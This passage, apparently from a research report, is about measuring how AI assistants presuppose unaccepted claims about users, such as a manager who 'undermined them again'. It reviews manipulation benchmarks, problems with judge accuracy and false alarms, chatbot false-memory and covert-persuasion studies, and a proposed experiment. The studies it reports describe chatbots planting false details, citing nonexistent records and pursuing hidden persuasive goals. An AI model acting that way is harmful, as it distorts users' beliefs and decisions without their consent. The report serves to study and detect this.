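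The benchmark has 160 such scenarios, each with several versions of the conversation, for a total of 800 tests. An assistant gets credit for a pair of versions only if it acts when the user accepted the proposal and asks when the user ignored it, so always acting or always asking scores nothing. Four lightweight models from 2026, with various memory systems, never got more than 23% of the pairs right.

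Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation show this. The ledger, together with a check before any consequential action, raised one model's score from 6% to 56% and another's from 13% to 49%. Both models already had the full conversation history, so they evidently weren't using the information in it.

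Their benchmark covers proposals that the assistant makes openly, not claims that it presupposes. Users may not notice the claim presupposed by "again", whereas they have at least seen an offer to decline sales pitches, even if they ignore it. Even open proposals often get no clear answer. In the WildChat logs, users did not respond to 24.3% of proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. Two annotators agreed closely on whether users had accepted proposals in the benchmark (a kappa of 0.91), but its conversations were written to make acceptance easy to judge.

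Real users are harder to classify. If someone writes "She isn't undermining me again", poorly designed software might record the earlier undermining as something the user said, because of the word "again". A user might also write "She's always been like this" three turns after the assistant suggested it. The user is now making the claim, but possibly because of the assistant's first reply, so the ledger should also record who introduced each claim.

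Recording the two parties' interpretations separately may help. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) used GPT-5 to annotate about 13,000 phrases from conversations in which one person guides another along a route, using maps that differ slightly. Each annotation records which landmark the speaker meant, which one the listener took it to be, and whether the conversation gave enough evidence to tell. Complete misunderstandings were rare, but when one map had two parked vans and the other had only one, the listener could say "okay" and head for the wrong van. A user who accepts "last time" may similarly be thinking of a real incident that the assistant has no information about. The ledger should then record that the user accepted that some earlier incident occurred, not that both parties know what happened.

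### Judging what remains

An evaluator can test whether a claim is common knowledge by showing it, without the conversation, to several people or to a model. They will mostly agree that a company of any size has an HR department, but they can't know whether this user's manager has undermined anyone. The fact-checking prompt in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* allows only the answers "true" and "false". Those answers suit claims about the world, but for the claim about the manager, a third answer, "can't tell", would be the most informative.

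An evaluator can also partly test whether a claim matters to a decision. The evaluator could have a model answer the user's request twice, once with "she has done this before" added to the message and once with "she has never done this before". If the advice changes from going to HR to asking the manager for her reasons, the claim matters. A model's answers can vary even when the message stays the same, so the evaluator would have to repeat this several times and compare the results with those from adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the manager's car.

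Deciding whether a reasonable person could dispute a claim is the hardest step to automate, because it depends on values and on how much the reader trusts the user's account. Two people should make this judgement independently, and the evaluator should publish how often they agree. Garassino and colleagues did not report an agreement rate for the presuppositions they identified as potentially manipulative in politicians' speeches and ChatGPT's imitations of them.

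A model judge can also disagree with human judges. In the 2026 study of conditionals, a model judged the other models' explanations against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Two doctoral students in linguistics answered the same questions and agreed with each other 89% of the time and with the model 79% of the time. A linguist had written that checklist for one type of sentence, so a model judging what is contestable in ordinary conversations could easily do worse.

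Judges do better when told what to look for. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes the instructions for a judge that scores whether an assistant corrected a false presupposition in a user's question. The judge receives the question, the false presupposition and the correct information, and answers 1 or 0. A judge of illicit updates has no such reference information, but the earlier steps can supply something close to it. The judge can then answer a specific question, such as "Does this reply treat it as settled that the manager has undermined the user before?", which is much easier than "Is there anything manipulative in this reply?"

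### Following a claim through later replies

Once the ledger contains a specific claim, a model can search later replies for it fairly easily, even if the wording changes. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) suggests that an open-ended search is less reliable. In a frustrating coding session it describes, a user said they would return to a framework and unify it in the future, but needed to escape a loop today. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today," and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". It treated the unification as rejected, when the user had only postponed it.

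Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families, in 40 scripted sessions, and asked them to assess it. None noticed the reversal without help. The test used a single exchange from Bensen's own work, one person scored the answers, and some prompts changed along the way, so it can't show how often models miss such reversals. But it suggests that a judge should compare a later reply with the user's original words and not with the assistant's restatement of them, which may sound like agreement.

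Stored memories deserve a separate check. Chen and colleagues looked at what two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had saved about proposals that users had ignored. The assistants recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Assistants with access to the full history also carried out an ignored proposal 23 to 44 percentage points more often than they took the same action when nobody had proposed it.

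If memory systems do this to open proposals, they probably do it to presupposed claims too. An evaluator who reads only the visible replies would miss the memory entry "has a manager who undermines them" until it appeared in a later conversation.

### False alarms

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies contain an illicit update, and that a judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other replies. These numbers are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable for a judgement on which people often disagree.

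| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an illicit update | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doesn't contain one | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. The judge is fairly accurate, but clean replies outnumber replies with illicit updates by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the clean ones produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of the rest. For half the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about 4% of the clean replies. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found that hidden aims in models' outputs are hard to detect for much the same reason, since false alarms far outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare.

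A person can read 135 flagged replies in a few hours and throw out the false alarms, though the ten missed cases stay missed. This works for finding examples to fix. Estimating how common the problem is requires a correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, that is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the right answer. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 8%, the same 135 flags would mean that 7.6% of replies contain an illicit update, and if it were 12%, only 2.2%. People would have to check about 900 clean replies by hand to narrow the false-alarm rate even to between 8% and 12%.

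Comparing uncorrected flag counts can also make a bad assistant look nearly as good as a better one. If another assistant's replies contained twice as many illicit updates, 100 in 1,000, the same judge would flag 170 replies, only 26% more than 135.

### What existing benchmarks score

Several benchmarks use models to judge conversations for manipulation, but none has a category for presupposed claims. None of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count covers such claims either.

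*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions. The six are favouring the developer's brand, trying to keep the user chatting, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Each prompt was designed to provoke one pattern, and judges found that pattern in 48% of conversations overall and in 79% of those that tested for sneaking.

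DarkBench's sneaking category comes closest to the problem here. If the user had asked for a summary and the assistant had written "Your manager has repeatedly undermined you", a judge could have counted that as sneaking. But the question about HR doesn't rephrase anything, and DarkBench uses only one reply to each of its 660 prompts, so it can't track a claim through a conversation. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) expands the benchmark to ten main categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The additions include exploiting a user's admitted lack of knowledge and evading the substance of a question, but none covers treating a claim as settled when the user hasn't accepted it.

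Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer in *CogManip*. They gave 13 models a hidden goal in each of 1,000 scenarios and had them talk for four turns with a model playing the user. A judge then scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10. The scoring rules for fabrication include "subjective assumptions disguised as common knowledge", which describes "again" fairly well. The rules for strategic sandbagging describe an assistant that poses as neutral so that the user accepts its framework without much thought. A good judge might therefore give the question about HR some points, but the score wouldn't show whether the assistant had presupposed the claim, stated it or invented a statistic.

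The judge's instructions also favour false alarms. Under them, even one superfluous sympathetic remark can be manipulation, and the judge shouldn't give a zero lightly. Its scores correlated at 0.459 with those of human annotators, after adjustment for how harshly each annotator scored. Yue and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation does show that the judge and the annotators were responding to some of the same things, but it leaves most of the variation in the human scores unexplained. The judge could also read each model's private reasoning, where the model had written down its strategy. A developer checking real conversations may not have that reasoning, and if the model made an honest guess, its reasoning would contain no such strategy.

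Users' complaints wouldn't make a better standard. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises DarkBench for leaving out whether users notice the patterns. In its study, 34 people saw pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. They readily spotted false claims of authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery and other tactics that resemble an assistant's normal manner, or thought them acceptable, especially when concentrating on a task. A presupposition in a reply about an email is likely to go unnoticed too.

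Chen and colleagues' benchmark would be the easiest to adapt. The assistant's first reply would presuppose that the manager had undermined the user before, instead of making an open proposal. In one version the user would confirm this, and in the other they would just ask for the email. The assistant would pass only if its later replies used the history in the first version and either asked about it or left it out in the second. An assistant that always or never mentioned people's pasts would therefore fail.

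## Measuring the effect on users

Scoring transcripts can show how often an assistant presupposes things about a user's manager, but researchers have to test people to find out whether users come to accept them. In the closest experiment so far, researchers planted false details about a robbery.

### A chatbot that asked leading questions

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. A control group of 50 then played a short game and took a memory test. The other three groups of 50 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which presupposed something false. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The others presupposed a knife, a backpack,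 a brown hoodie and a tattoo, using words such as "when", "after" and "the".

One group answered the questions on an online form. Another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. The last group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which asked the same questions and commented on the answers. The memory test then included a direct question about each false detail, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Elizabeth Loftus, whose 1975 leading questions were the model for the online form, was one of the researchers.

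The table shows the percentage of the false details that people remembered seeing.

| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Online form | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

These figures are percentages of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe them as percentages of users. On average, people who talked to the generative chatbot remembered 1.82 of the five false details.

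On the first day, the form produced 10.8 points more false memories than asking no questions. The scripted chatbot's result did not differ significantly from the form's (p = .59), so there is no clear evidence that a chat window makes the same questions more misleading. The generative chatbot produced 9.6 points more false memories than the scripted one, a significant difference (p = .04).

The generative chatbot also gave feedback. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to describe wrong answers about the five details as consistent with the evidence. When one participant answered "yes" to the camera question, it replied that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Another participant wrote that they weren't sure there was a robber with a tattoo. That kind of objection ought to block a presupposition, but the chatbot replied, "Your response does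 not coincide with the records we have," and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

The 36.4% figure therefore reflects the combined effect of false presuppositions, repetition, praise and an appeal to records that didn't exist. People also thought they were talking to a police chatbot, which they might expect to have records. Few assistants would defend what "again" presupposes this strongly if a user questioned it.

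In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus says that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, and that feedback on people's answers affects them too. The experiment is better evidence for the second claim, since the two chatbots differed mainly in their feedback. Testing the first claim would require another group that read plain statements such as "The robbers arrived by car." Without that group, we can't tell how much of the form's 10.8 points came from presupposing the false details rather than just mentioning them.

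Over the following week, the gap between the generative group and the control group shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4, and it was the only difference between groups that was still significant. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable, because the generative group's score hardly changed while the control group's nearly doubled. But the control group's score may have risen because of the memory test itself, which had asked everyone about a car, a knife and a tattoo on the first day. A week later, some people may have remembered the car without remembering that it came from a question.

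*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared a misleading chatbot with a misleading text. The 180 participants read an article and then read an AI-written summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The summary and the chatbot each came in an honest and a misleading version, making five conditions. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), each condition had 36 people, and the articles concerned elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

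People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. According to the study's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

This suggests that a conversation can mislead people more than a page of text, but the two differ in many ways. In a conversation, people type their own messages and may meet the same falsehood several times in different words. The comparison also doesn't separate falsehoods that the chatbot stated from any that it presupposed. The test measured what people remembered of the article only minutes after they read it, and someone can misremember an article about Thai elections without believing anything new about Thailand.

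### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions in nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish how often a model uses manipulative devices (its propensity) from how much this changes people's beliefs or actions (its efficacy).

Participants in two of the three groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal such as winning support for a policy. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. For the other, they didn't specify any cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of chatting.

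A language model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, or turning the user against other people
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for cues, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Presupposition isn't on the list of cues, so the 8.8% could leave out a good deal of manipulation. A model that isn't allowed to lie or invent facts can still write "when you sign the petition", which presupposes that the user will sign, to somebody who hasn't decided.

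More cues didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both chats were more effective than the cards on three of the four measures, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, even though one contained cues more than three times as often. On investments, asking the model to use cues made people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but made no clear difference to the other measures. On supplements, asking for cues made people more likely to switch sides, and the model with only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

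The individual cues also had mixed results. Users were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other people or made users doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so they don't prove that appeals to fear backfire. The model may have used them because the user was already resisting.

Not all the change was manipulation, either. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because good arguments can change minds too. They suggest the investment chats did so well partly because people could explore the technical details, which the cards didn't allow. Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, so an effect found among American users may not hold elsewhere.

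Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between tactics and effects in everyday advice. Their 1,035 participants each chose a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The model had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a benign hidden aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest.

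Ratings moved by about 16 points on average. This figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. Some of the movement is probably people failing to put a slider back where it was. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful aim (an odds ratio of 2.01), which is better evidence of an effect.

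Shen and colleagues also ran the conversations through existing tools for detecting lies, manipulation and unethical persuasion. Nearly all the tools' scores were unrelated to how far people's ratings moved. The best predictor, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14 with that movement. The researchers' own list of 17 tactics doesn't include presupposition.

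A count of illicit updates could be just as poor a guide to what users believe. An assistant that writes "again" about users' managers in every third reply might mislead few people if they all know their managers well. An assistant that makes an illicit update only once a month might mislead more people if its users have just received a frightening diagnosis and accept everything it takes for granted.

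### Warning people as they chat

Smith and colleagues tested their warning interface, DISARM, with a version of the same manipulative chatbot. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's harmful goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. After adjustment for the topic of conversation, the difference was about 12 points (95% interval 8 to 16). The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than they lowered people's willingness to act on its advice, so distrusting an assistant's intentions doesn't always stop people from following its advice.

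DISARM had an advantage that a real product wouldn't have, because the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and the interface read its plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels barely agreed with either researcher's (0.01 to 0.11).

A warning about a presupposition doesn't have to identify a motive, so it could be given even when the model has guessed honestly and there is no plan to detect. Software could compare the reply with what the user has written and add a note beside the word "again" saying, "You haven't mentioned an earlier incident." Nobody has tested a note like this, but the user would know what to check.

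The study also looked at 1,927 messages from people who had been warned that the chatbot might be manipulating them. Of these messages, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% argued with the content, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (r = 0.28), though those who found its advice convincing would have had less reason to resist. If people so often show no resistance with a warning on the screen, few are likely to question the assumption behind a word like "again" when nobody has pointed it out.

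### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a presupposed claim with the same claim stated outright by an assistant. An experiment could do this by giving people one of three versions of an assistant's reply: one that asserts a false claim, one that presupposes it and one that omits it.

The researchers need to know that the claim is false, so participants shouldn't write about their own managers. They could play an employee at an invented company and read six months of the employee's messages, in which the manager gives one of the employee's projects to a colleague only once. Each participant then asks an assistant for help with an email to the manager and gets one of three first replies.

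| Version | The assistant's first reply |
|---|---|
| Absent | "Your manager has given one of your projects to a colleague. What should the email say?" |
| Presupposed | "Your manager has given one of your projects to a colleague again. What should the email say?" |
| Asserted | "Your manager has given one of your projects to a colleague. She has done this before. What should the email say?" |

The false claim is that an earlier handover took place. A claim about "undermining" would be closer to the conversations that cause concern, but whether something counts as undermining is too open to interpretation to have a right answer.

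The rest of the conversation has to be the same for everyone. The assistant should follow a script that never mentions the earlier handover again, since Chan and colleagues' results show how much feedback can add. If a participant objects, the assistant should back down in the same words in both versions. The replies should also sound equally confident. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found with 304 participants that detailed and moderately confident answers changed beliefs most, so adding "I think" or an example to the asserted version would spoil the comparison.

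The researchers would take five measurements.

| Measure | When | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | During the chat | Whether the participant questions or denies the earlier handover |
| Acceptance | In the finished email | Whether the email treats the earlier handover as real |
| Decision | After the email | Whether the participant also complains to HR |
| Belief | After the decision, for half the participants | How likely they think it is that she had done this before, from 0 to 100 |
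| Delayed belief | A week later, for the other half | The same rating |

To classify objections, the researchers could adapt the scheme that Smith and colleagues used to sort messages into 16 kinds of response. Three people applied it with good agreement (0.82, where 1 is perfect). The researchers would also need to record which claim the participant is objecting to, because someone who writes "I don't want to sound angry" is resisting the assistant without disputing the earlier handover.

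The form could include a box for background so that most emails give some history. Decisions mean more if they cost something, so Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up part of a bonus payment. Here, participants could spend part of their bonus on advice about making a complaint.

Half the participants answer the belief question right after the chat and the other half a week later, because answering it once may change the second answer, as may have happened in Chan and colleagues' control group. For the same reason, nobody should rate the claim before the chat. Asking "Has she done this before?" at the start would also tell people what to look for. Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief switch, where somebody changes sides, from a belief shift, where they become more or less sure. Both measures need a rating beforehand, but the group that never sees the claim can serve as the baseline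 instead.

Let *A* be the share of participants in a group who accept the claim. The effect of presupposing it, as opposed to stating it, is the difference

*D* = *A*(presupposed) − *A*(asserted)

Suppose that 200 people see each version, and that 60% accept the claim when the assistant presupposes it and 45% when the assistant asserts it. These figures are invented. *D* is then 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

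√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 5 to 25 points. The researchers could be fairly confident that presupposing the claim made people more likely to accept it, but they would not know whether the effect was slight or large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of only 5 points, they would need nearly 1,600 people per group.

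*D* could also be negative, as readers' low ratings for "again" in the Nazca story suggest.

The group that never sees the claim provides a baseline for comparing *D* with the claim's total effect. Suppose that 10% of that group mention an earlier handover, perhaps because they misread the messages. Stating the claim would then raise acceptance by 35 points, and presupposing it would raise acceptance by 50. Most of the damage would come from including a false claim at all, so a developer who only turned every "again" into a plain statement would prevent less than a third of it.

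Comparing the measures would show how the damage happens. If people object less to the presupposed claim but don't believe it any more than the asserted one, presupposing hides the claim without making it more convincing. If they include the claim in the email but say a week later that the event never happened, they accepted the claim without believing it.

One sentence about one manager isn't enough evidence, so a full study should use many claims and several triggers, including "realise", "stop" and "now that". Presupposing a false claim might help it most when people could have caught it. To test this, the study could give some participants only the last week of messages, so that they can't check whether there was an earlier handover. A fourth version of the reply, asking "Has she done this before?", would show developers what they would gain by having the assistant ask.

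Researchers could then combine the results with transcript scores. If 5% of an assistant's replies contain an illicit update, and presupposing a claim raises acceptance by 50 percentage points, about 25 in 1,000 replies would lead somebody to accept a claim they otherwise wouldn't have. This estimate is rough because people may read more carelessly when the manager is invented and nothing depends on the email, and because they know an invented manager much less well than their own.

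### Debriefing

In the debriefing, researchers have to tell participants directly that the claim was false and that there was only one handover. Participants who are told only that the assistant used manipulative language could accept that and still think the manager had done it before. Researchers should then check that participants have understood, as Akbulut and colleagues did with a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz.

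Debriefing may not undo all the effects of taking part. Smith and colleagues told all their participants at the end what the chatbot had been trying to do, but people who had chatted without warnings still rated its advice more favourably than people who had seen warnings. General trust in AI assistants also fell in both groups, which may be reasonable but is still a lasting effect. Smith and colleagues didn't repeat the belief rating after the debriefing, so it isn't known how much of the 15-point shift remained. The proposed experiment could measure this with a final rating after the debriefing, which would take a few seconds.

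Debriefing is harder when a study measures delayed belief, because the researchers can't tell participants the truth until the week is over, and some won't come back. Chan and colleagues lost only six of their 200 participants, but even those six would need a message explaining what was false. A week of believing something untrue about an invented manager does no harm, but a participant misled about a real manager might confront her before the debriefing.

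Researchers could study users' opinions of their real managers without planting any claims in the conversations. A company could randomly give some users a version of its assistant that makes fewer presuppositions, then ask all the users a week later what they think of the managers they had discussed. No user would see more unsupported claims than usual. The researchers wouldn't know which beliefs were true, but if users of the usual version thought worse of their managers on average, the assistant would be the likely cause. Users would still have to consent, since researchers would read their conversations about other people.

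### Simulated users

Evidence suggests that users simulated by language models differ from people in ways that matter here. Simulation would be much cheaper than using human participants, and a developer could run thousands of conversations overnight without paying bonuses or debriefing anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues generated extra conversations about public policy with simulated participants. The model used more manipulative cues in these conversations than in those with real people. They think this is because simulated and real participants behave differently. If so, simulated users can distort even a measure of the assistant's own behaviour.

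Models are also poor at predicting how far a person's beliefs will move. Shen and colleagues gave each of four models the conversations and each person's first rating, and asked it to predict the second. The predictions correlated moderately with the real changes (0.38 to 0.46) but were wrong by 14 to 17 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have done about as well, since people's ratings moved by about 16 points on average.

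Models that simulate users may be particularly weak at handling false presuppositions. Sieker and colleagues chose false claims that they expected people to reject outright, yet Mistral 7B went along with most of them, unlike GPT-4o. They didn't give the same questions to people, so the comparison with humans rests on what linguists would expect. Even so, the result of a simulation would depend heavily on which model played the user.

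Simulated users also can't reproduce the effect of a week's delay on a person. A person may forget where an idea came from but keep the idea. A model either still has the conversation in its input, including the word "again", or has no record of it.

Researchers can still use simulated users to rehearse the study before paying 600 people to take part. The rehearsal can show that the assistant's script makes no sense after certain replies, or that the messages contain accidental hints of an earlier handover.
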